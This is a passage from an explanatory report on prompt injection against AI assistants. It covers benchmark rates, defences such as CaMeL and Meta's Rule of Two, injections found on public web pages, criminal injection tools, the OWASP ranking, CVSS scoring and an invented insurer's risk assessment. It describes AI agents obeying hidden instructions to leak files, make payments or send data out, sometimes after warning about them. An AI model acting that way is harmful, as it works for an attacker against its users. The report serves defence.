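Test results also depend on where the attacks came from. Gray Swan took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in one of its competitions and tried them on all 13 models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A test built from old attacks on weak models will therefore make almost any new model look safe. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the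 results to tell the models apart.

Small changes to a test can also reveal weaknesses. Chang and colleagues changed properties of 40 office cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, such as whether the injection concerned the same topic as the user's request. Some of the altered attacks succeeded where the originals had failed.

An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees no reply, so they can't learn from each failure as the attacker in Deep and colleagues' experiment did. Many tests leave out this limit. If the assistant is a packaged product, though, the attacker can buy a subscription to it and practise on that. The limit gives more protection to a company that built its own assistant, as long as outsiders can't talk to it directly.

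### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

Prompt injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 0.21%, 8.5% and 7.6% in three tests within about three months. The tests used different methods, so none of these figures is the model's true rate. OpenAI averaged over single attempts, Gray Swan counted an attack on a scenario as successful if any of 15 attempts worked, and PromptArmor used long office tasks.

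The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the rate in Gray Swan's test was 8.5%. The same calculation gives 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 27% in Gray Swan's test. The size of the improvement from Sol to Astra also depends on the test. The success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test, about 3 in Gray Swan's and just over 4 in PromptArmor's.

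An agent's task can matter more than the model it runs on. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. A company that reads "0%" in a system card needs to know which of these settings resembles its own.

Testers can also get very different success rates from one set of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest against agents built on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, a success rate of about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The contest rate is lower because it includes all the failed attempts.

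Even a large test can miss some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. With all nine benchmarks combined, 13% of the possible pairs of properties still never occurred. An assistant with a long-term memory may face the attacks that these tests leave out.

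### CaMeL on one email task

Filters and training lower the chance that an injection works. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to make certain injections harmless even if they influence the model. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, and it tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the signed contract to the address in this morning's email from Osei, a client. An attacker has sent a convincing email in Osei's name.

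1. A planning model reads the employee's request and a list of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find this morning's email from Osei, extract the address, fetch the contract and send it to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The software gives the email to a second model and asks for an email address. This model has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the second model has no means of doing so, and the program contains no such step.
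4. The software labels each piece of data. The address carries a note that it came from an outside email, and the contract carries a list of the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the software applies a rule that the company wrote in advance. The rule might allow a contract to go only to people on its list of readers. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the software stops and asks the employee.

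Separating the two models prevents the attacker from adding a step to the plan, but the attacker can still supply a false address because the plan uses an address from that email. The labels and the rule are meant to catch false addresses.

None of this depends on recognising the attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. But the company has to get the rule right. If it had allowed contracts to go to any address in a client's email, CaMeL would have sent this contract to the attacker.

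### What the limits cost, and what they miss

CaMeL moderately reduced an agent's usefulness in tests. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, which include email, banking and travel booking, compared with 84% without CaMeL. The reduction is much larger for some requests than for others. For example, the planning model can't plan the steps for "Do whatever Osei asks in this email" because they are in text it isn't allowed to read. Strict rules also produce many requests for approval, and an employee who approves thirty a day will probably stop reading them.

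Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only the agent's actions and the movement of data. The model still confuses instructions with data. If the employee had asked for a summary of the email, a hostile sentence in it could have made the summary false, and the software would have had no action to block. CaMeL would not have stopped a stranger's payment description from making a bank's assistant tell a customer that their account was in danger.

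Tracking the origin of data also depends on correct labels. Chang and colleagues note that a system that trusts internal email gives no protection against a dishonest employee. An agent may save a hostile instruction to its memory and read it back weeks later as trusted guidance, so a company must also control what the agent may write there. A system that blocks all influence from untrusted sources can't do tasks that need information from them, such as finding a supplier's new delivery date.

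These designs are poorly suited to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent, for example to produce presentations in a certain way. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) hid hostile instructions in 23 skills and combined them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time. Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps little here, because the user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. CaMeL is also a poor fit, because its planner relies on the plan coming from the user's request.

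In one case tested by Schmotz and colleagues, a presentation skill tells the agent to back up every file to an outside server. This is sensible if the company runs the server but theft otherwise, so they tested some attacks with a company policy in the system prompt that either allowed or forbade the action. A company can avoid much of the problem by letting staff install only reviewed skills.

### Meta's Rule of Two

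Few companies will build a system like CaMeL, but any company can limit the combination of abilities it gives an agent. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a guideline published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions.

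Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is wider because it includes changing something as well as sending data out. The NCSC's recruitment system reads strangers' CVs and holds applicants' private details, and it passes Willison's test only because it cannot send data out. If it could reject candidates automatically, it would still pass that test but fail Meta's. Meta's rule therefore covers some corrupted decisions as well as data theft.

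Meta's rule limits what a successful attack can do, so it has no attack success rate. The rule also restricts useful systems. People want email assistants because they combine all three properties. A company can keep all three and have a person approve each reply, or give up one, for example by letting the assistant read only mail from colleagues.

A system with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, Meta's rule, like Willison's test, would allow the shop's assistant that repeats a false warning from a product review.

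### Whether better models will be enough

The case for relying on better models rests mainly on recent results. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests, and against the best model in FrontierBreach they succeeded in only 2.4% of cases, on tasks that PromptArmor had designed to beat it. Greater resistance also makes little noticeable difference to users, who do notice every approval request. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind does not claim that its training will stop every adaptive attack. SecurityWeek describes the realistic aim as making attacks harder and more costly, much as companies already do with phishing.

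Others hold that a company should never depend on the model's resistance. Deep and colleagues argue that the component under attack cannot also enforce the defence. Schmotz and colleagues expect neither larger models nor simple filters to solve the problem, and want software that controls what an agent may do based on the task and the data involved. David C similarly advises assuming that injections will sometimes succeed.

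Much of this disagreement is about what success rate for attacks is tolerable. Suppose the assistants of 1,000 employees each read one hostile email. At Astra's 0.21%, about two attacks would succeed. At 2.4%, about 24 would. If the assistants can only draft replies for an employee to check, a company can probably tolerate either number. If they can pay invoices, two may be too many, and no model has reached zero in every test. Attackers also improve, since criminals can use the same automated methods that OpenAI and Google use to find weaknesses.

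The evidence favours design limits wherever a single successful attack would do serious harm. It doesn't support relying on them alone, because they don't catch false summaries, dishonest colleagues or hostile skills. In those cases, the model's judgement may be the last protection.

Design limits also help when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Under its default instructions about when to ask the user first, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of the tests for improper disclosure. A rule in code that checks who may receive a contract applies equally whether the wrong address came from a stranger's email or a mix-up between two clients.

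## How often attacks happen, and how the risks are ranked

Tests show how often injections work once a model reads them, but there is much less evidence on how often models encounter them. Researchers have searched the public web for injections, but a company's assistant mostly reads mailboxes, shared folders and customer records, which outsiders cannot search.

### Injections on public web pages

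Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages a month, for phrases common in known prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people checked the results.

Many of the remaining injections were either pranks, such as instructions to answer in a silly tone, or attempts by businesses to make AI assistants recommend them. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

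Malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for monthly changes in the archive's size.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the matches by hand or in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

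The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
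| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 injections in the last row asked for the system prompt, and only four asked for secrets. Site operators had placed more than three quarters of all the injections, usually where human visitors would not see them. Much of this activity stems from a dispute over AI systems copying publishers' pages and has little to do with stealing a company's data.

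Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models followed the injections in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML. The HTML shows that a passage is invisible to readers, and a developer who strips out the HTML removes that clue. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

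Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search missed injections in images, most injections in other languages, and any text that a site shows only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media.

*Fooling AI Agents* describes individual attacks that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in its own monitoring data. In December 2025, the team reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The scammers had hidden text on the page to convince any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Other pages were designed to make agents send payments, reveal sensitive information or destroy data. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building and hiding such text. It knew of no confirmed case in which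 the advertising trick had fooled a working ad checker.

Because defenders can rarely see which techniques succeed, Unit 42 grades attacks by the attacker's intent. A clumsy attempt to wipe a server therefore counts as critical even if it would fail on every current model. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common injections are on the web.

Some attackers are after money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. According to ThreatCluster's *Zscaler AI Manipulation Campaigns Exploit Indirect Prompt Injection Techniques*, Zscaler found a similar scam disguised as technical documentation. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign,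 but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and suspects that attackers share tools.

### Tools for sale to criminals

None of these searches could have found EchoLeak's email or the payment description at bunq, because neither was on a public page. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are now building tools for such private channels. The research came from Proofpoint, which sells email security.

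According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, sellers on closed criminal forums offer programs that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Invitations are a particular problem because calendar software may add them automatically, so an assistant that summarises the week could read one its user never accepted.

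An advertisement for a tool does not prove that the tool works. Proofpoint itself doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. However, antivirus programs did not flag that file, which contained no malicious code.

Proofpoint has not yet seen criminals use prompt injection by email regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers suspect that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint would benefit if customers feared the technique, so its statement that it is still uncommon is more credible than a warning would be.

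### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

Companies that cannot measure these risks often start from a ranking. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The table combines descriptions from an SC Media article that OWASP helped to produce and from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the application security company Invicti.

| Rank | Risk | Rank in 2025 | What can happen |
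|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text, or an instruction hidden in an image or recording, makes the model depart from its developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs does damage |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Someone tampers with an outside model, dataset or other component |
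| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data or fine-tuning distorts the model's behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cheap requests trigger expensive computation or overload the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A convincing wrong answer leads to a wrong decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Outsiders obtain the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
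| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search index behind RAG let attackers plant results or infer other customers' documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software acts on the model's output unchecked, for instance by fetching an image |

The categories overlap. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection (1), disclosed sensitive information (2) and got the data out through an image that the browser fetched automatically (10). A company that worked only on the top three risks might have left that last path open. Improper output handling fell in the ranking because the other risks had become more urgent, according to Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs.

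Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories. The community vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data would not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

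Misinformation had the largest gap between the vote and the data. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. Invicti thinks that many teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer, whereas an agent may act on it. For example, if an assistant reports a nonexistent flaw, an engineer could waste hours on it. Misinformation rose only two places, which Invicti considers too cautious.

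Practitioners, by contrast, ranked prompt injection first, but incident counts alone would have kept it out of the top ten. Averaging the ranks would not have left it in first place. If it had come first in the vote and eleventh in the data, its weighted average would be 3.5, compared with 2 for a risk that came second in both. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low incident count.

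### Three explanations for the missing incidents

OWASP attributes the gap between prompt injection's top risk ranking and the small number of recorded incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". But few incidents would also be recorded if attacks were rare or victims did not notice them.

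The strongest evidence for OWASP's explanation is that the best current models resist most injections in tests and large providers add their own filters. But many companies use weaker models or have no specialist staff, and if defences explained the low count, those companies should still have many incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, defences are a poor explanation for the low count.

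More of the published evidence suggests that serious attacks are rare than that they are common. Khodayari and colleagues found four attempts to obtain secrets among more than 15,000 injections, Google found few serious attempts, and Proofpoint does not yet see injection by email at scale. The researchers who found EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no real attacks that had used them. But an attacker targeting one company would send an email rather than publish a web page, so searches of web pages are weak evidence of how often targeted attacks happen.

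Attacks could also easily go unnoticed, because methods like those used on Copilot and Rovo leave the user little to see. But thieves usually want to use what they steal, so if attackers were already using injections to empty bank accounts or collect passwords on a large scale, some victims would probably have traced their losses to an assistant. This argument is weaker for information that a thief can use quietly, such as a merger plan.

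Another weakness of the incident data is that vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products. EchoLeak has an entry, although nobody is known to have used it against a customer. But an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may never get one. The number of entries therefore depends on what researchers choose to examine and publish, and the count for each category also depends on how entries are labelled. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), a database entry for EchoLeak, mentions prompt injection in its description but has the tag "Command Injection". OWASP's classifiers had to choose among overlapping categories for thousands of such records.

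The three explanations predict different results from evidence that companies and providers could collect.

| Evidence | If defences work | If attacks are rare | If attacks go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that filters blocked | Many | Few | Possibly few, since the filters miss them |
| A new search of old emails with a better detector | Few that got past the filters | Few | Many that got past the filters |
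| A decoy assistant with weak defences and planted keys | Frequent thefts | Hardly any | Frequent thefts |

The search of old emails would be the most useful for an individual company, because it already has them. If it searches three million messages and finds no injections, it can be about 95% confident that injections of the kind its detector recognises make up less than one message in a million. That would be good evidence against mass attacks, but a targeted attack may need only one email, written to look like ordinary business.

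Large email and assistant providers could show how often attacks happen by publishing how many injections they block per million messages and how many they later find they missed. Companies may not be required to report much of this. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Europe's newest reporting deadline, which took effect in September 2026, covers other things.

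For now, rarity is the best-supported explanation for the public web, but nobody has published enough data to choose between the three explanations for email and documents. OWASP can still reasonably rank prompt injection first if it is ranking what could go wrong as companies give agents more power. The ranking doesn't show how often attacks happen or which risk is most likely to cause a loss this year.

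Some people who accept OWASP's general advice dispute its ranking. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and fix their own security gaps. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That may suit an agent whose mistakes can be reversed, but quick detection does not recover a customer file that has already left the company.

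### The arithmetic behind EchoLeak's 9.3

OWASP ranks kinds of risk, while security teams commonly compare individual flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Positive Technologies lists EchoLeak at 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1, where scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. Assessors rate a flaw on eight measures, and a fixed formula turns those ratings into the score.

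| Question | Answer for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes ("changed scope") | Changes the formula |
| How much confidential data can get out? | High | 0.56 |
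| How far can the attacker alter data? | Low | 0.22 |
| How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | Not at all | 0 |

The first four weights give the exploitability, a measure of how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The last three weights give the impact. CVSS first combines them so that several kinds of damage count for more than one, but never for more than the whole:

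1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

With changed scope, it then converts this number as follows:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

The part with the fifteenth power takes away less than 0.01 here and matters only for flaws with a greater impact. Finally, CVSS adds exploitability and impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because of the changed scope, and rounds up to one decimal place:

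1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.3

The formula is precise, but applying it requires some judgement. EchoLeak needed no click, but the employee had to ask Copilot a question. If the scorer had counted the question as user interaction, the fourth weight would have been 0.62 and the score 8.2, which is rated high rather than critical.

### What the score leaves out

CVSS does not measure the probability that a model will follow an injected instruction. The closest metric is attack complexity, which can only be rated low or high. Changing EchoLeak's rating from low to high would reduce its score to 7.5, but an injection that works nine times in ten and one that works once in a thousand could both receive either rating. The difference in success rate matters a great deal if the attacker has one chance, but less if the attacker can write to a thousand employees. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand,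 a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The published score also doesn't depend on whose assistant the attacker reaches. EchoLeak scores 9.3 whether the victim is a trainee with an almost empty mailbox or a finance director with ten years of board papers. CVSS lets a company adjust a score for how much confidentiality matters to it, and for EchoLeak that setting alone can lower the result to 7.6 or raise it to 10. But the setting has only three levels and describes a system as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish between two employees who use the same assistant.

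How a customer should respond to a high score also depends on who runs and repairs the software. A company that runs the software itself might need to do emergency work overnight to fix a flaw scored 9.3. For a packaged assistant that the supplier repairs, such as Copilot, the same score is mainly a reason for the customer to review again what the assistant can read.

OWASP has responded with a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which Invicti lists among the nine frameworks that the 2026 Top 10 refers to. A 2025 draft of AIVSS rated an agent on ten properties, including its autonomy, tools and memory, and averaged the result with the flaw's CVSS score. Unlike CVSS, this accounts for the fact that the same injection can do more harm through an agent that pays invoices than through one that only summarises them.

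Averaging can understate a serious flaw, though. If a flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3 and the assistant rated only 3 for its agent-like properties, the average would be 6.15. That score would suggest a moderate problem, even if the assistant could read every contract in the company and an attacker could steal them all. The ten properties also don't measure how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. An assessor who reports a success rate alongside the severity score also needs to record the model version, the task and the date of the test.

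## A worked risk assessment of an invented insurer's assistant

Alderhof is an invented insurer in the European Union that sells home and travel policies. Its new assistant reads claims emails, searches customer files, drafts replies for staff to send, and approves payments of up to €500 by itself. The standards and laws in this assessment are real, but every figure about Alderhof is invented, including the test results, probabilities and costs.

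Alderhof's AI security engineer has to advise the company on whether to switch the assistant on. That advice depends partly on how many hostile emails will arrive. Nobody has published good data on this, so the engineer has to assume a figure and show how much the advice would change if the figure were different.

### The guidance and its current status

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI risks against them, choose controls, and get management's approval for the risk that remains. Companies can use other frameworks alongside it for the details.

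The engineer can find test procedures for prompt injection, RAG systems and agents in OWASP's *AI security testing*. OWASP also publishes an AI Testing Guide with individual tests for direct injection, indirect injection and leaks of sensitive data. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is unfinished. NIST released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's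 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

The preliminary draft gives each recommended outcome a priority from 1 to 3. NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it would prefer to drop these levels, partly because priorities differ between industries. The engineer can use the draft as a checklist but should not rely on its priorities.

### Scope, owner and limits

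The engineer starts with a page describing the assistant's purpose and what it may do. Alderhof's assistant may not reject a claim, set a price or change a customer's personal details. The page also lists the model version and the fallback, in which staff handle claims by hand and customers wait two days longer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to document the scope of its AI management as a whole, and a page like this documents the scope of one system. NIST's draft advises companies to identify which business outcomes rely on AI, tell users about its known limitations and prepare backup plans.

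The claims director owns the risk because the director's department benefits from the assistant, and the director has the budget to repair it and the authority to switch it off. The engineer has none of these, so the engineer's signature on a risk would not commit anyone to act on it.

The company then sets criteria for how much risk it can accept, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It should do this before testing, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results. Under Alderhof's invented criteria, the claims director may accept any one risk with an expected loss of up to €10,000 a year and a loss of up to €100,000 in the worst year in twenty. Larger risks go to the board. Travel claims often include medical notes, so the data protection officer must also give written advice on any risk to those notes.

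### Data, tools and suppliers

Alderhof receives 40,000 claims emails a year and holds 300,000 customer files, which contain addresses, bank details and medical notes. The assistant has separate tools for searching the files, creating a draft and approving a payment. An outside provider runs the model, and a cloud company hosts the rest of the system.

While listing these, the engineer finds two permissions that nobody chose deliberately. The search tool can open any customer's file, whoever sent the email. The payment function limits each payment to €500 but does not limit the number of payments per claim. It pays only into the bank account already in the customer's file.

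OWASP recommends listing every outside source of an agent's input, including retrieved documents and tool results, before testing. The table lists these sources for Alderhof, along with the outputs. All entries are invented.

| Text | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Claims staff, the model provider |
| Repair firms' reports | 85 outside firms | Claims staff, the model provider |
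| Notes in customer files | Claims staff, who often paste in customers' words | Claims staff, the model provider |
| Policy wording | Legal department | Anyone |
| System prompt | Two developers, after a colleague's review | Developers, the model provider, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it |
| Draft replies | The model, then the handler who edits them | The handler, the recipient, and any server from which the draft loads an image |
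| Payment descriptions | The model | Finance staff, the customer, the banks |
| Stored prompts and answers | Users and the model | Alderhof's security staff, and the provider's staff for 30 days |

The assistant meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta: strangers can write to it, it can read private files, and a draft that loads an image can send data out.

### Duties under EU law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Alderhof is the controller of its customers' data because it decides why and how to use it. The model provider and the cloud company are processors, which handle the data on Alderhof's behalf. Article 28 lets Alderhof use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Their contracts must restrict them to Alderhof's documented instructions and require them to secure the data, delete or return it when the service ends, and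 allow audits. A processor also needs Alderhof's written authorisation before it brings in another company to handle the data. These clauses support the supplier checks described earlier.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Alderhof plans to use a new technology on many people's medical and financial information, so it should carry one out. The assessment can reuse much of the engineer's work, but it has to cover harm to the customer as well as to the company. A customer might lose a job because of a leaked diagnosis, even if the leak cost Alderhof only a modest sum. If a high risk would remain despite the planned controls, Article 36 requires Alderhof to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

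ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires a company to assess what its AI could do to individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on when and how to carry out this assessment.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Alderhof's assistant handles claims and sets no prices, so it probably falls outside this category. The engineer should record that reasoning, because the classification could change if Alderhof started selling health insurance and used the assistant's summaries to price it.

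These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date. The amendment did not postpone the transparency duties for AI systems that deal directly with people, according to the same guide. Alderhof's staff send every reply themselves, but those duties could become relevant if the assistant began writing to customers on its own.

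Most EU insurers must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has its own rules on technology suppliers and incident reports.

### Abuse scenarios and tests

An abuse scenario describes someone who could cause harm, what they can write or access, and what they want. NIST's (2026) draft classification of attacks on AI agents can help an engineer notice a missing scenario because it is arranged partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The engineer should also include accidents, such as a draft that reaches the wrong customer.

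The engineer tests a copy of the system that contains invented customer data and a payment function that logs requests without paying anyone. OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and sending hostile text by the route that real text would take. Alderhof's test emails therefore pass through the company's mail filters. Sending them straight to the model would test a weaker system than the one customers use.

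Before any attack, the engineer sends ordinary claims to check that the assistant and its controls work normally. Otherwise, an attack might appear to fail only because the search was broken. The engineer also prepares an automatic check for each attack. The check for data theft looks for an invented customer's details in requests to a server that the engineer controls. According to OWASP, checking for an attack's effects is usually more effective than scanning the model's answers.

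| Scenario | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant leak another customer's file or approve payments | 20 hostile emails, ten runs each | 4 successes in 200 runs |
| A customer turns one claim into many small payments | Direct calls to the payment function, without the model | Refused every payment over €500, but accepted 20 payments of €500 on one claim |
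| An employee uses the search to open forbidden files | Direct queries to the search index from three staff accounts | Returned no forbidden files |
| The assistant confuses customers who share a name | 100 ordinary emails from such customers | 1 draft contained the other customer's details |
| The model provider leaks stored prompts | Decoy keys sent weekly for four weeks | No alarm |
| A repair firm's report contains hostile instructions | None, because the upload system has no test copy | Unknown |

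OWASP recommends testing the payment function and the search index separately from the model. The index fails if it returns a forbidden file, even if the model then does not use it. The last row also belongs in the report, because OWASP treats an untested route as a finding. Until someone tests that route, Alderhof keeps repair firms' reports out of the assistant's context.

### Scoring four successes in 200

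Four successes in 200 runs is an attack success rate of 2%. With so few successes, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.02, and n is the number of tests, 200. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The result is (0.0296 ± 0.0217) / 1.0192, or about 0.8% to 5%. The engineer would need roughly 750 tests to estimate a rate near 2% to within one percentage point.

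The engineer assumes that 50 hostile emails a year will reach the assistant. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

At 0.8% it would be about 33%, and at 5% about 92%.

The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.02, or one a year. The engineer puts the loss from each at €40,000, made up of €10,000 in false payments and €30,000 for investigation, legal advice, contacting customers and compensation. This assumes, cautiously, that every success causes both kinds of loss. The expected annual loss is therefore €40,000, with a range of €16,000 to €100,000 across the interval for the success rate.

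The 64% is less reliable than it looks, because the attempts are probably not independent. One of the 20 emails worked in four of its ten runs, and the other 19 never worked. An attacker will probably send many copies of the same email. Suppose that each year one attacker picks one of these 20 emails at random and sends it 50 times, and that the 19 emails that failed in the test never work. In one year out of twenty, the attacker picks the effective email and succeeds about 20 times, which costs Alderhof €800,000, and in the other nineteen years no attack succeeds.

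The average is still one success and €40,000 a year, but the chance of any success in a year is now about 5% instead of 64%, and the bad year is far worse. Real attackers would probably fall between these two extremes, and they might improve an email that failed. The interval of 0.8% to 5% has a similar weakness, because ten runs of one email give less information than runs of ten different emails.

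Both the expected loss and the loss in a bad year exceed Alderhof's limits, so the claims director cannot accept the risk as it stands. OWASP advises against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes only because they seldom appear in tests. It suggests giving more weight to harm that an agent can do without human involvement, that persists between sessions, that spreads to other agents or that nobody can reverse. A leaked medical note therefore deserves more weight than a false draft, because a handler can delete the draft but nobody can undo the leak.

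### A sample finding

A finding has to let a developer repair the fault and someone else check the repair. OWASP asks for the steps to reproduce the fault and the rate at which it occurred. The engineer keeps the hostile email itself in a restricted test record. All the details of this example are invented.

| Part | Finding 1: A stranger's email can expose another customer's file and trigger payments |
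|---|---|
| Evidence | On 16 and 17 November 2026, the tester sent 20 hostile emails through the test system's mail filters, ten times each. One email succeeded in four of its ten runs. Each time, the draft window requested an image from the tester's server, and the image's address contained an invented customer's name and diagnosis. In two of these runs, the assistant also approved 20 payments of €500 on one claim. The test record lists the model, prompt and tool versions. |
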